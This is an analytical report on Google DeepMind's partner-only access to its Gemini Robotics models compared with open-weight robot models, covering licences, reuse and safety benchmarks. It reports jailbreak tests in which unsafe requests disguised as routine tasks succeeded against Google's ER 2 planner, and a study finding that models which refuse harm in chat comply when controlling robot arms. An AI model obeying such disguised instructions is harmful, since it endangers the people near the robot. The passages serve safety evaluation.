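Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, told WIRED that the company's plan for robots is "a bit like an Android play", according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind taps Boston Dynamics' former CTO*. Android is Google's operating system for phones, which many manufacturers use. Hassabis wants a system based on Gemini that can work "almost out-of-the-box" on any robot body, humanoid or not.

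This is a stated commercial goal, and it explains why Google works so closely with robot makers. Gemini Robotics needs robots to run on, as Android needed phones. Working with three hardware companies lets Google learn what a shared model must be able to do before extending it to hundreds of machines.

But Google publishes Android's core code, and any phone maker can use it. The same strategy for robots would eventually give other companies broad access too, so partner-only access fits Hassabis's plan best as a temporary stage.

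### Why the reasoning model is public and the VLAs are not

A good account of Google's policy has to explain why the company makes its reasoning model public but restricts its VLAs. The table shows how well each reason explains this difference.

| Reason | Stated or inferred | How well it explains the split |
|---|---|---|
| Learning how people use the model and how safe it is | Stated by Google for the on-device VLA in 2025 | Partly. Both kinds of model started with testers, but only the reasoning model became public |
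| Safety depends on the robot body | Inferred from Google's model card | Well for untested robots, poorly for those Google has already tested |
| Liability | Inferred | Weakly. The EU directive covers both kinds of software |
| Adapting the model and supporting customers | Partly stated by Physical Intelligence; inferred for Google | Well, since only the VLA usually needs post-training |
| Protecting the weights | Inferred by Understanding Robots | Well for the on-device VLA, less well for a VLA on Google's servers |
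| Partners' robots, factories and data | Stated by Boston Dynamics and Physical Intelligence; inferred for Google | Explains why Google wants partners, but not why it excludes others |
| Becoming the "Android" of robots | Stated by Hassabis as a goal | Poorly. The goal favours wide access |

The first reason looked stronger in 2025 than it does now. In March 2025, Google DeepMind said it was working with testers "to guide the future of Gemini Robotics-ER", and it made that reasoning model public six months later. The larger VLA was still restricted 20 months after its launch. Google may have found safety problems, or the VLA may need longer tests because it controls the hardware. Google has not published test results that would show which explanation is right.

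Google's internal safety reviews also don't explain why the VLAs are restricted while the reasoning model is public, because both go through the same process. Parada wrote that one team assesses the likely effects of all the Gemini Robotics models, and that a Responsibility & Safety Council then reviews those assessments.

Publishing a reasoning model can be risky even though it only produces text, because that text can set a robot in motion when it calls a VLA or a navigation program. In Google's own test, according to Infobae, the public ER 2 model resisted only 82% of instructions that disguised an unsafe request. If the possibility of dangerous instructions were enough to justify partner-only access, Google would have restricted ER 2 as well.

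When ER 2 operates Boston Dynamics' Spot, it chooses from functions that the company has already built. A VLA generates the robot's movements directly, and a newly adapted one may produce movements nobody has seen before. The choice of user matters more with a VLA because the user has to supply the controllers and limits that Boston Dynamics already provides for Spot.

The body-dependence argument can't explain why Google restricts access for robots it knows well. Google has tested its VLAs on Franka arms, which other companies and laboratories also own. It could open a hosted VLA for that one machine, with speed and force limits in the software, and keep other robots on the waitlist. It may not have done so because of the cost of support or because it wants to keep a commercial lead.

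Competition may also explain why Google released its reasoning model publicly. When Parada presented ER 1.5 in 2025, she compared it with OpenAI's GPT-5, which came second across 15 academic benchmarks and was already on general sale. A developer who couldn't get Google's model could have used OpenAI's for much of the same work. Google therefore had little to gain by holding its model back, and a public release could attract developers to its cloud services. This is also an inference, but it doesn't assume that one of Google's two models is more dangerous than the other.

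### Safety reasons and commercial motives

One objection is that a company can cite safety to justify a restriction it wants for business reasons. The only reason Google has given for restricting a VLA concerns safety and feedback, but the restriction also protects its technology and rewards the companies that supply its robots. The three closest partners are all robot makers that can help Google sell its models to industry. Outsiders can't tell from the announcements alone whether Google chose them for their safety expertise or their business value.

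Restricting access to selected partners may be a justified precaution even if the developer profits from it, because the same choice can serve both safety and business. Boston Dynamics's engineers know their robots well, which makes the company both a careful tester and a useful commercial partner. Weave's count of human interventions is also useful for both purposes, since each intervention costs money and marks a moment when the model couldn't be left alone.

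Motives matter more for how long the restriction lasts. If Google is waiting for evidence of safety, it could say which results would be enough and release the VLA first for the robots it has tested most. A company protecting a commercial lead has no reason to do either while the lead lasts. By November 2026, Google had announced neither a safety threshold nor a public release of a VLA for any robot, so it is hard to believe that safety is the only reason. The delay would also make sense if the model still needs weeks of expert attention for each new job.

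## The case for open weights, and the case for keeping a model in-house

A robot maker that can't get Google's VLAs can download one from another developer. Physical Intelligence, the chip company NVIDIA and the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi have published the weights of models that control robots. Google once did the same with RT-1 and RT-1-X, two of the four families of open VLAs that outside researchers tested in *VLATest* (2024). Figure and Tesla, by contrast, develop AI only for their own humanoids.

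### What users can do with the weights

*OpenVLA* (2024), the paper that introduced an early open VLA, gave two reasons why few people used existing models. Their developers had revealed little about how the models worked or the data used to train them. They also hadn't shown how to adapt the models to new robots on ordinary hardware.

Being able to inspect a model matters because a VLA can move a robot smoothly while making too little use of its camera images. *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (2026) describes how this happens. Xiaomi's model produces a short run of movements at a time, and the robot carries out one run while the model computes the next. To join the runs smoothly, Xiaomi's engineers gave the model the movements the robot was already about to make. But successive movements tend to be alike, so the model could learn to copy them instead of using the images. A robot with this fault might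 keep making folding movements after someone had moved the towel.

Xiaomi changed the model so that only the first few movements in a new run could draw on the old ones. Anyone with the weights can test whether the change worked by moving the towel and watching how the robot responds. They can also measure inside the model how much each movement depends on the camera image. A customer of a hosted model can do the towel test but can't take that measurement.

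Adapting a model costs far less than training one. Training OpenVLA took two weeks on 64 data-centre chips, but a user can fine-tune it on a consumer graphics card. Physical Intelligence (2025) found that 1 to 20 hours of robot data were enough to adapt its first open model, π0, to a variety of tasks.

NVIDIA's newest robot model, GR00T 2, needed even less in the company's own tests. On 50 tasks the robot had never practised, it succeeded 40% of the time, rising to 71% after one demonstration per task and 95% after five, according to Infobae's *Nvidia presentó un modelo de IA que enseña a robots* (2026). The five demonstrations totalled less than three minutes of robot data, and the extra training took about half an hour on one gaming graphics card. However, NVIDIA picked the 50 tasks from those on which the model succeeded more than 80% of the time after five demonstrations, so users shouldn't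 expect 95% on an arbitrary new task.

Customers of Physical Intelligence's API can fine-tune a model too, but they have to upload their recordings and use the method the company offers. A factory that has the weights can keep video of its production line on its own computers. Users with the weights can also try fixes that the developer hasn't thought of or doesn't consider urgent. For example, *Enhancing Linguistic Generalization of VLA* (2026) describes fine-tuning OpenVLA on artificially generated instructions to help it handle requests worded in different ways.

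An open model can also run without a network. π0 needs a graphics card with a little over 8 GB of memory, according to Physical Intelligence. Xiaomi's model takes 80 milliseconds to compute a sequence of movements on a consumer card. GR00T 2 Turbo, a smaller version of NVIDIA's model, takes 124 milliseconds on a computer inside the robot. Both times are well below the half-second delay that Understanding Robots describes as a possible safety problem.

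Finally, users can keep the copy they have if the supplier changes its terms, unless the licence says otherwise. This matters for anyone building a product on an earlier version of GR00T, because NVIDIA still hadn't announced a licence for GR00T 2 by 18 November 2026, according to *Nvidia abre el software de GR00T 2 para robots en diciembre* (Maldonado, 2026). If the new terms are worse, a company can stay with the version it has, though it would then have to fix any faults itself.

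### How much developers publish

"Open" can mean that developers release the training data, the training code and the weights, or only the weights and enough code to run them. OpenVLA, a model with 7 billion parameters, is close to the first kind. Its developers trained it on 970,000 robot demonstrations from Open X-Embodiment, a public collection that pools more than 70 datasets, and released the data, the code and the weights. But they built it on three existing models, including Llama 2, for which Meta published the weights but not the training data, so outsiders can't check everything that went into OpenVLA.

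*OpenEAI-Platform* (2026), a more recent project, also relies on public datasets and provides the full training code so that "everyone can reproduce and improve the model from scratch". The training still starts from Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model that another developer had already trained.

Companies have generally withheld more. In February 2025 Physical Intelligence released π0, a model with 3.5 billion parameters, in a repository called openpi. The release included the weights, code to run and fine-tune the model, and several versions adapted to common research robots. The company trained π0 on Open X-Embodiment and on recordings from seven of its own robot platforms, but it does not list those recordings among openpi's contents. It also warned that π0 "may or may not work for you", because it had developed the model for robots unlike those most laboratories own.

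Physical Intelligence added a stronger model, π0.5, to its open releases in September 2025, according to Zeeklog's *π0.5 开源*. Its best models are now behind an API waitlist it opened in October 2026, so publishing one generation of a model evidently doesn't commit a developer to publishing the next.

Xiaomi-Robotics-0, from February 2026, has 4.7 billion parameters. Xiaomi trained it on public robot datasets and its own recordings of people steering robots (338 hours of taking Lego apart and 400 hours of folding towels). Xiaomi published the weights from before and after post-training, along with the code to run them. The paper's list of released material doesn't mention these recordings or the training code. An outside team can use the towel-folding model but can't check the 400 hours of recordings to see which kinds of towel are missing.

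In July 2026 Xiaomi presented a successor in three sizes, from 2.6 to 10.5 billion parameters. This time the company had more than 100,000 hours of recordings, mostly of people doing tasks with handheld grippers. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) states that the code and weights "will be released".

NVIDIA's GR00T models are for humanoids and other robots that handle objects. The first, from 2025, had 2.2 billion parameters. For the version called N1.7, NVIDIA relied heavily on first-person video of people working. NVIDIA reported that increasing this video from 1,000 to 20,000 hours more than doubled the average share of a task that the robot completed.

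GR00T 2 predicts a video of the next few seconds along with the movements that would produce what the video shows, so it can learn from videos that contain no robot commands. NVIDIA calls it a "world action model" rather than a vision-language-action model (VLA), although it does the same job on the robot. The company trained it on 402,730 hours of human video, 10,184 hours of people using handheld grippers and 23,500 hours of remotely operated robots. It has published 100,000 hours of the human video, about a quarter, and allows commercial use.

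According to *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？* (易, 2026), NVIDIA planned a December 2026 release of the GR00T 2 weights, the code and a method for adapting the model to new robots. NVIDIA says the manufacturer Foxconn is already applying the model to server production, Siemens is evaluating it for industrial uses, and Nexuni is testing it on laundry. So NVIDIA also gives chosen companies a model first, but it has set a month for publishing it.

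### Which licences allow commercial use

Research teams can download almost any of these models, but a company that wants to sell a robot has to read the licence more carefully. In *EARLY ACCESS*, NVIDIA described GR00T N1.7 as a "significant milestone" because its licence covers production use, which removed a barrier for companies that could only test earlier versions. But N1.7 first came out as an early-access release, which NVIDIA presents as a way to build prototypes and do research before the full commercial release. A licence that allows production use therefore doesn't guarantee that the developer considers the model ready for it.

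NVIDIA has also called N1.7 "the first open and commercially viable robot foundation model". This claim is hard to reconcile with openpi, which was already licensed in February 2025 under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that allows commercial use.

The licence for π0.5 is less clear. LeRobot's *π₀.₅ (Pi05)* page on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, lists the licence as "gemma", the name of Google's terms for its Gemma models, but LeRobot's documentation for the same model lists Apache 2.0. This may be because the code and the weights have different licences, since open models often contain parts of earlier models that have their own terms. A start-up would want a lawyer to confirm which terms apply before it shipped a product that uses the model.

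NVIDIA also has more than one licence for its open models. Its Open Model Agreement of April 2026 allows commercial use and lets people distribute modified versions. Its Open Model License Agreement attaches further conditions to a model and anything derived from it. A company can't tell from the word "open" in an announcement which licence it would be accepting.

### LeRobot and cheap robot arms

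The weights are of little use without software that connects them to a robot. Hugging Face, which NVIDIA said in September 2026 it was buying, develops a free library for this, LeRobot. Cadene, Aliberts and colleagues (2026) explain in *LeRobot* that the library lets a user record demonstrations by steering the robot by hand, store them in a standard format, train or fine-tune a model on them, and let the model control the motors. The model can run on a separate, more powerful computer while the robot carries out the movements it has already received.

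LeRobot supports the SO-100 and SO-101, arms that people can build from published designs and 3D-printed parts for about €225 each. The two-armed ALOHA costs about €21,000. The library also includes SmolVLA, a small VLA with 450 million parameters. In a test at full numerical precision on a consumer graphics card, SmolVLA needed 1.75 GB of memory and π0 needed 13.32 GB.

By September 2025, more than 2,200 people and groups had shared over 16,000 datasets in LeRobot's format. More than half came from the two cheap arms, the SO-100 and SO-101, but users downloaded data from established research robots far more often. The 588 datasets for the Franka Panda arm had almost 1.9 million downloads, while the 9,126 for the SO-100 and SO-101 had about 600,000. Cheap arms have brought many more people into robot learning, but much of the data these people use still comes from large academic projects.

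### How often outsiders reuse open models

Evidence on reuse is patchy. The figures below come from NVIDIA's *GR00T-N1-2B* page, LeRobot's model page, two software directories (Ecosyste.ms and Enterprise DNA), Cadene and colleagues, and NVIDIA's account of its work with Hugging Face.

| Release | Measure | Count |
|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1, NVIDIA's first version | Downloads in one month, spring 2025 | 2,534 |
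| GR00T N1 | Adapters (small trained add-ons), spring 2025 | 4 |
| π0.5, LeRobot's copy | Downloads in one month, around January 2026 | 1,725 |
| openpi code | Stars (users' bookmarks) on GitHub | 937 in February 2025; 12,128 by May 2026 |
| Datasets in LeRobot's format | Shared by September 2025 | Over 16,000 |
| NVIDIA's open robot dataset | Downloads in total | Over 15 million |

These numbers show steady interest, but they don't measure how many robots run on open models. Download counts can be too high, because one laboratory can download a file 50 times, or too low, because a company can download it once and copy it to 50 machines. People can star a repository without ever running the model. The derived models on Hugging Face also vary a great deal. According to Miical's *pi05-base*, one of them is π0.5 converted to work with different software, with no further training.

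Cadene and colleagues found that LeRobot users uploaded more versions of ACT, which is not a VLA, than of any other model. ACT is a small model that learns a single task from as few as 50 demonstrations and needs retraining when the conditions change. That may be enough for someone with one robot arm and one task. General-purpose models matter more to researchers and to companies with many different tasks. Papers that build on the weights or test them are better evidence of that use than download counts.

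### Why companies give robot models away

NVIDIA earns its money from chips, so it benefits when more people train and run robot models, whoever made them. Even openpi requires an NVIDIA graphics card. In a press release, NVIDIA (2026) presented its open models as part of a "full stack" that also includes its Jetson computers for robots and CUDA, the software for programming its chips. A developer who starts with GR00T can switch to other hardware, but it will be easiest to stay with the NVIDIA hardware that GR00T was designed for.

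NVIDIA follows the same strategy with the Isaac GR00T Reference Humanoid Robot, a design for university laboratories that it announced in mid-2026. The robot combines a body from the Chinese company Unitree, five-fingered hands from Sharpa, an NVIDIA Jetson Thor computer and the GR00T software. It is nearly six feet tall, weighs 150 pounds and has 75 degrees of freedom, 44 of them in the hands, according to IT-Online's *Nvidia Isaac GR00T is a reference for academic research* (2026). Researchers keep control of their recordings and logs, and can use just the parts of the software they want. ETH Zurich and the Stanford Robotics Center are among the institutions planning to use the robot.

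If labs use the same robot, a model adapted in Zurich should take less work to run at Stanford. But *Nvidia unveils open humanoid robot for university research* (Mitchell, 2026) describes the launch as part of an effort to push NVIDIA's hardware deeper into robotics research, and Mint (2026) notes that the company wants to sell more processors. The robot also relies on a Chinese-made body, so the planned US ban on future sales of Chinese-made robots could cut off the supply even though the software is open.

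Physical Intelligence gave a different reason for releasing π0. It said that solving the hardest problems in robotics would take the whole community, and it hoped that others would share larger datasets and new methods. In the same post, it invited companies to get in touch about customised models. A free model can work as an advertisement, which may help explain why the company published an early model and later offered its best ones through an API.

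Luma AI, a start-up known for video generation, makes the argument against concentrated power most directly. In June 2026 its chief executive, Amit Jain, said that critical robotics software shouldn't be "controlled by one or two or three companies" (Capelouto, 2026, *Luma AI launching robotics lab anyone can use*). Luma was opening a robotics laboratory where outside engineers could build systems on its technology, and Jain called this "an open science effort".

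The concern is reasonable, because if most robots depended on two or three models, one supplier could affect whole industries by raising prices or dropping a type of robot. But Luma's laboratory offers access to Luma's own platform, so a team that builds on it depends on Luma much as a tester depends on Google. Downloadable weights would address Jain's concern better. He also has a business to promote, and its backers include the Saudi-owned company HUMAIN and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. He doesn't want everything shared with everyone, since he called for "quite a bit of separation" between the US and China in critical systems, including robotics.

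### Nobody can recall published weights

Open weights are permanent, which appeals to users but is also the main objection to releasing them. Even if Physical Intelligence deleted openpi, Miical's converted copy of π0.5 would remain on another account.

Suppose a VLA with published weights made one kind of arm swing violently whenever a camera briefly cut out. The developer could publish a corrected version and a warning, but it couldn't install the correction on anyone's robot and wouldn't have a complete list of people to warn. If it hosted the model instead, it could replace the faulty version for every customer on the same day. Open weights let users repair the model themselves, but this helps most if they have good engineers, and the users who most need a recall are probably the ones who wouldn't notice the fault.

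Open developers can reply that a downloaded VLA doesn't do much until someone has prepared it for a robot. Miical's copy, for instance, leaves out the figures that scale the model's numbers to a particular machine's range. These differ from robot to robot, so whoever runs the model has to supply them. This makes careless use less likely, but it won't stop a capable team that intends harm.

### Keeping the model and the robot together

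Figure, an American start-up, develops a model called Helix for its own humanoids. It has so far talked only about selling the software and the robot together, according to Understanding Robots. Tesla is taking the same approach with its humanoid, Optimus, and is converting part of its car factory in Fremont, California, to mass-produce it, Mint reports.

The best argument for keeping a model in-house is that one company can test the whole machine. It knows the cameras, the hands, the balance software and the exact version of the model, and no customer will post-train the model or attach a different gripper without its knowledge. The model therefore doesn't end up on robots its developer is unfamiliar with, though someone still has to assess each site. This arrangement makes thorough testing possible but doesn't guarantee that Figure or Tesla does it.

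A company that keeps its model in-house can also update it more easily. It can try a new version on a few of its own robots, extend it to the rest, and go back to the old version if something goes wrong. It can change a robot's hand and the model at the same time, and it can run the model on the robot without giving the weights to another manufacturer.

The company also keeps the data. Each time a robot drops something, the recording comes from a body and sensors the company knows, and no competitor sees it. Physical Intelligence has to reach an agreement with a partner to get similar recordings. This arrangement may be less attractive to the factory that buys the robot, since video of its production line could go to the manufacturer. If the robot injures somebody, the manufacturer can't easily blame an outside AI supplier, which is good for the injured person and gives the manufacturer a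 strong reason to be careful.

When a developer keeps its model in-house, no other robot maker can use it. A company with an excellent new robot hand would have to develop its own AI, or find a supplier, before it could show what the hand can do. Understanding Robots argues that if every company did this, fewer newcomers could enter the field and the whole industry would progress more slowly. It cites an example from hardware, the Unitree G1, a cheap humanoid that researchers could modify, which went on sale in 2024. Many more people could then work on software for humanoids, and the sales gave Unitree money to improve its robots.

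Unitree's range also shows that open weights are useful on a robot only if its owner can program it. The journalist Timothy B. Lee bought the cheap version of a Unitree robot dog and found that he could steer it only with the controller provided. An owner of that version could download the models in this section but couldn't run any of them on the dog. Versions that the owner can program cost three to four times as much.

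A bundled system is also the hardest kind for outsiders to examine. If a humanoid running an open model keeps crushing paper cups, a researcher can run the same weights on another robot, or another model on the same robot, to find out whether the fault lies in the AI or the hand. With Helix or Optimus, a researcher who isn't working with the manufacturer can't make either swap. They could buy the robot, once it is on general sale, and count the crushed cups, but the next software update might make the count out of date. Google's partners can't see everything inside its VLAs either, but a company like Apptronik has its own engineers watching how the model behaves on its own robot. At Figure and Tesla, the people best placed to notice a fault all work for the company that would have to pay to fix it.

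## Does partner-only access improve safety review?

A developer that shares its model only with partners lets some outsiders examine it, but chooses who they are. Whether this makes the model safer depends on the kind of review, of which there are four. The developer runs its own tests before release. Partners try the model on real robots. Independent testers, who have no stake in the result, check the developer's claims and look for faults it missed. The integrator assesses the risks of one robot doing one job at one site, as robot safety standards require.

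| Form of release | Developer's own tests | Partners' or customers' tests | Independent tests | Assessment of an installation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house only | Yes | Only on the developer's finished robots | Only on a finished robot, once it is on sale | Possible; one company knows both the model and the robot |
| Selected partners | Yes | Yes, often with the developer's help | Only if the developer admits the tester | Possible; the integrator may be able to question the developer |
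| Public API | Yes | Yes, by any customer | Yes, until the developer changes or retires the model | Possible, but the model may change afterwards |
| Open weights | Yes | Yes, by anyone with a suitable robot | Yes, for as long as someone keeps a copy | Possible on a fixed version, often with little support |

Partner-only access mainly obstructs independent testing. To improve safety review overall, it has to make the other kinds of review enough better to compensate.

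### What the ASIMOV benchmarks measure

Google DeepMind's main public safety tests for robots are the ASIMOV benchmarks, which it introduced in March 2025. They mostly test semantic safety, meaning the ability to recognise danger from context.

For one part of the first benchmark, people took photographs and wrote a context and an instruction for each, according to TensorFlow's *asimov multimodal manual val*. They chose examples in which a model has to look at the picture to judge the instruction. "Heat up this cup", for example, is a reasonable request unless the photograph shows a metal cup in front of a microwave. Another part uses real images with undesirable elements added, according to a separate TensorFlow entry.

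The validation sets for these two parts have only 59 and 50 examples. On the set of 59, one answer changes the score by 1.7 percentage points, and a score of 90% has a margin of error of about eight points. A set this size is too small to rank two good models reliably, though it can still show that a model is bad.

The second version, ASIMOV-2.0, has three parts, according to *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots at work. ASIMOV-Injury tests whether a model can assess how badly someone could get hurt. ASIMOV-Constraints tests whether it stays within a particular robot's limits, such as how hard it may push or how far it may reach. ASIMOV-Video tests whether it can detect danger developing in a video. The developers used generative AI to make realistic images and videos of situations turning from safe to unsafe, according to *ASIMOV Benchmarkv2*.

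Google DeepMind shows a similar task on its safety page. A model is given a video of a child near an electrical outlet and identifies electric shock as the risk and 3.5 seconds as the last chance to intervene. Recognising the danger at four seconds would be too late, so a test like this has to measure timing as well as understanding.

*ARC* summarises three weaknesses that ASIMOV-2.0 revealed. Models understood danger better in text than in video. No model reasoned adequately about the limits of a specific robot body. Smaller models meant to run on a robot scored lower than large cloud models, which is a problem because a robot without a network connection has to use a smaller one.

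In July 2026 Google added ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests a reasoning model while it directs a VLA. The model should refuse unsafe calls to other software, predict whether the robot can do a task, and ask a person when it is unsure. For example, if someone asks for "the bottle" and the table holds both water and bleach, the model should ask which one.

Google DeepMind's launch announcement gave no ASIMOV-Agentic scores and referred readers to a separate safety report. It did give scores from two other safety tests, and Utomo (2026) reproduces those scores in *Gemini Robotics 2: what DeepMind's own numbers show*, on the blog of the software company eesel.

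| Model | Following safety instructions | Human proximity (1 metre) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | 47.2% | 51.1% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 | 97.9% | 93.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 95.9% | 77.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 91.4% | 83.4% |

ER 1.6 was already public when it got these scores, so any developer could build a robot on a planner that followed safety instructions less than half the time in Google's test. Its successor did far better four months later. Google evidently didn't require a high score on this test before releasing a reasoning model publicly.

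The proximity score is a single percentage, so it doesn't distinguish between missing a person and stopping when nobody is there, though only the first is likely to injure someone. Google's streaming service for ER 2 also accepts at most one image per second, according to Utomo. A person walking at normal speed covers more than a metre in that time, so a robot that relied on the service alone might get no warning until the person was within reach. This is a good reason to take seriously Google DeepMind's statement that its stopping feature is not a guaranteed safety system.

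### The conflicting jailbreak scores

Google DeepMind released ASIMOV-Jailbreak on 10 November 2026. It tests whether a model follows an unsafe request disguised as a routine task. Infobae describes hundreds of such instructions across dozens of scenes, while UA.News gives a total of 1,500 prompts.

News reports give two pairs of scores, each comparing ER 2 with Gemini 4 Argon, a more capable language model from Google. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) has the same figures as Infobae but describes them differently.

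| Source | Argon | ER 2 | What the scores measure, according to the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infobae | 99.5% | 82% | Resistance on ASIMOV-Jailbreak |
| EconoTimes | 99.5% | 82% | "Jailbreak resistance", which Google did not identify as an ASIMOV-Jailbreak score |
| UA.News, citing Ars Technica | 98.8% | 73.5% | Safety rate against attempts like those in ASIMOV-Jailbreak |

The two pairs of scores may come from different tests or from two ways of scoring the same test. If EconoTimes is right, 98.8% and 73.5% are more likely to be the ASIMOV-Jailbreak scores, but the reports aren't enough to be certain.

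In either case, Argon did much better and ER 2 failed often. If the lower pair covers all 1,500 prompts, about 400 of them worked on ER 2 and about 18 on Argon. But a robot benefits from Argon's better performance only if Argon checks its decisions. Infobae describes Argon as supervising the robot, while EconoTimes reports that Google presented it as a simulation engine that sped up the development of Gemini Robotics 2.5. A customer who builds a robot with ER 2 alone should plan for ER 2's failure rate.

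These tests also show little about how safely a VLA moves. A planner might correctly approve "hand the worker a bracket", but the VLA might then hit the worker with it. Google DeepMind came closer to testing this with version 2.5, which can review its reasoning during a task to avoid hazards. According to Infobae, safe task completion rose by 33% with obstacles nearby and by 43% with people nearby.

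Those figures are improvements over the older model, not success rates. A relative gain of 43% would bring the new model to about 72% if the older one finished half its tasks safely near people, but to only about 29% if the older one finished 20%. A factory manager deciding whether people can work beside the robot needs to know how often the new model finishes tasks safely and what happened in the unsafe cases.

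### What the 96% at Mercedes-Benz leaves out

The Mercedes-Benz trial is the best public example of what a partner can add to a developer's tests. A laboratory can copy a car assembly line's bins and trays, but it can't easily reproduce months of small changes in lighting, parts and the people walking past. Google DeepMind reported that Apollo 2 sorted brackets with a 96% success rate.

The sources describe the robots' work differently. Infobae calls it kitting, or gathering the parts for each car in the right order, and EconoTimes calls it pick-and-pack. UA.News writes that the robots "assembled" components, which would be harder than putting brackets in trays.

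None of the three explains what counted as a success. Suppose it meant placing one bracket, and each tray held ten. If errors were independent and the robot couldn't correct them, a 96% success rate would mean it filled only about 66% of trays without a mistake (0.96 multiplied by itself ten times). If a success meant filling a whole tray, 96% would be much more impressive. Infobae reports that the robot corrected gaps by itself, so some mistakes it later fixed may have counted as successes.

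The number of attempts matters too, but the three reports don't give it. A robot that succeeds in 24 of 25 attempts has the same 96% success rate as one that succeeds in 9,600 of 10,000, but the second result is far better evidence of how the robot will perform next month.

Even a perfect success rate wouldn't show that the robot was safe. An attempt would count as a success if the bracket landed in the right place, even if the arm passed a few centimetres from a technician's head, while a bracket dropped inside an empty fenced area would count as a failure although nobody was in danger. To learn about safety, the companies would have to count contacts with people, emergency stops, unexpected movements and times when someone had to step in. They would also have to record how long people were near the robot, because a robot behind a fence has little chance to hurt anyone.

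Serious injuries should be rare, so a short trial is a poor way to measure them. If no injury happens in n independent attempts, the highest plausible injury rate is about three divided by n, at 95% confidence. After 3,000 attempts without an injury, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000. That would be unacceptable for a robot that repeats its task thousands of times a week. Near misses are more common than injuries, so they are especially useful to record.

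The companies may well have collected this information. A carmaker is unlikely to put a humanoid on an active line without assessing the risks, and its safety staff would want to know about every unplanned stop. Partner testing can therefore make the model safer even if outsiders never see the records. But the 96% figure comes from Google, which supplied the models.

Partners have mixed incentives as well. Apptronik doesn't want its robots to injure anyone, so it has a strong reason to report a dangerous fault to Google. It has less reason to publish the fault, because that could put off its own customers. The partner agreements are not public, so it is unclear whether Apptronik or Mercedes-Benz would be allowed to publish a fault.

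Kanishka Rao, a director at Google DeepMind, said it would be difficult to close the remaining 4% gap to nearly error-free repetitive work, UA.News reports. Parada added that developers have to choose between the highest accuracy in one situation and the ability to do many different tasks. A customer therefore shouldn't assume that a model can handle glass safely because it did well at sorting brackets.

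A developer can test a model with partners without restricting it. Google's reasoning model, which tracked the work in the same trial, belongs to a family of models that has been public since 2025. NVIDIA gave GR00T 2 to several industrial companies before the planned release of its weights. Early partner trials are a good reason to delay a public release, but not a reason to keep a model restricted after the trials have produced useful results.

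### Google's task results

Google DeepMind published more detailed results for Gemini Robotics 2 in July 2026. An article from the technology site MarkTechPost, republished by gmagazine, lists the same eleven success rates as Utomo. A single checkpoint controlled all the robots.

| Robot and hands | Task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo 2, Inspire hands | Pick up from a shelf | 76.3% |
| | Pick up from a table | 68.4% |
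| | Pick up from the floor | 45.7% |
| Apollo 2, SharpaWave hands | Unscrew a light bulb | 92% |
| | Tie a rubbish bag | 44% |
| | Seal a ziplock bag | 40% |
| | Screw in a light bulb | 36% |
| | Use a dustpan | 32% |
| Franka Duo, two-fingered gripper | Precise insertion | 89.6% |
| | Sort varied tools into kits | 78.9% |
| | General pick and place | 74.2% |

The 48.8% average for the five SharpaWave tasks would, alone, hide the difference between unscrewing a bulb and screwing one in. All five rates are multiples of 4%, which would fit 25 attempts per task, although Google may have used another number. If it used 25, the true success rate for screwing in a bulb could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 55%. Unscrewing would still be clearly easier, but the order of the four harder tasks would be uncertain.

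Version 2.5 was tested on a larger set of more than 200 tasks, including tying a bow on a gift box and moving liquid with a pipette. Google reported that success rates were 30% to 100% higher than before, depending on the task, and that the robots worked 20% to 30% faster. As with safe completion, a relative gain can still leave a robot unreliable. If its success rate doubled from 32% to 64%, it would still fail more than a third of the time.

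A developer can restrict a model to partners and still publish poor results. Utomo compared Google with other robot developers and found that Figure had published videos of its tasks but no success percentages, and that Tesla hadn't published success percentages either. Unitree had published no evaluation results for its open-source VLA, so releasing a model openly doesn't ensure that the developer shows how well it works.

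But outsiders can't check Google's numbers without access to the VLA. Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* points out that the numbers come from the company's own announcement, with no independent results. At present, an outside laboratory would have to ask Google for access before it could move the camera, use a different brand of light bulb, or count how often the robot broke the glass.

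To repeat most of these tasks, a laboratory would need a rare robot as well as the model. Utomo writes that Apollo 2 is a machine for collecting data and that Apptronik's commercial model will be Apollo 3. Even if Google published the weights, few laboratories could repeat the eight humanoid tests. Many laboratories already own Franka arms, so the main obstacle to repeating the three Franka tests is access to the model.

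### What independent testers have done with other models

Studies of open models show what outside testing can add. *VLATest*, the study mentioned in the previous section, generated thousands of simulated scenes, varying details such as the lighting, the camera angle and the number of distracting objects. It concluded that the models weren't robust enough for practical use. Simulation makes that many tests possible, though a model may behave differently on a real robot arm.

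RoboArena, a 2025 academic project, tested models on real robots. Evaluators at seven institutions used the same type of robot, built around a Franka arm, and chose their own tasks and surroundings. For each task, they ran two models without knowing which was which, then recorded which did better. They made more than 600 comparisons across seven models.

The organisers combined the comparisons into a ranking. A common way to do this is the Bradley–Terry method, which gives each model a strength score. If model A has strength *a* and model B has strength *b*, the chance that A wins is *a*/(*a* + *b*). A model with twice the strength of another should win two comparisons in three. The method can rank two models that were never compared directly, as long as comparisons with other models link them. The RoboArena team found that its approach ranked the models more accurately than conventional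 tests at a single site.

The evaluators' freedom to choose tasks is valuable because developers can't prepare for tasks they don't know about. Hiding the models' names also stops evaluators from favouring a famous laboratory. However, a ranking only shows which model is better, so the top-ranked model could still be too dangerous to use. The evaluators were also mainly comparing performance rather than looking for injuries.

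None of the seven models in that first study was a Gemini Robotics VLA. But the method doesn't require open weights, because the robots could query a model on Google's servers.

Independent researchers have also begun to test general-purpose language models as robot controllers. *Inspect Robots* (2026) presents reusable software for such tests and demonstrates it on a two-armed robot. The researchers gave five models from OpenAI and Anthropic four tasks, such as stacking bowls and capping a pen. They then gave six models, including Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, four unsafe instructions and measured how often each model refused. Setting up each benchmark and running a first model took less than two days.

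*Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) examines the same problem in more depth, using RoboHarm, a benchmark of five unsafe tasks. The researchers tested seven models in text and simulation, and six of them also on the real robot, using the same scenes each time. They concluded that models that refuse a task in chat do not reliably refuse it when controlling a robot.

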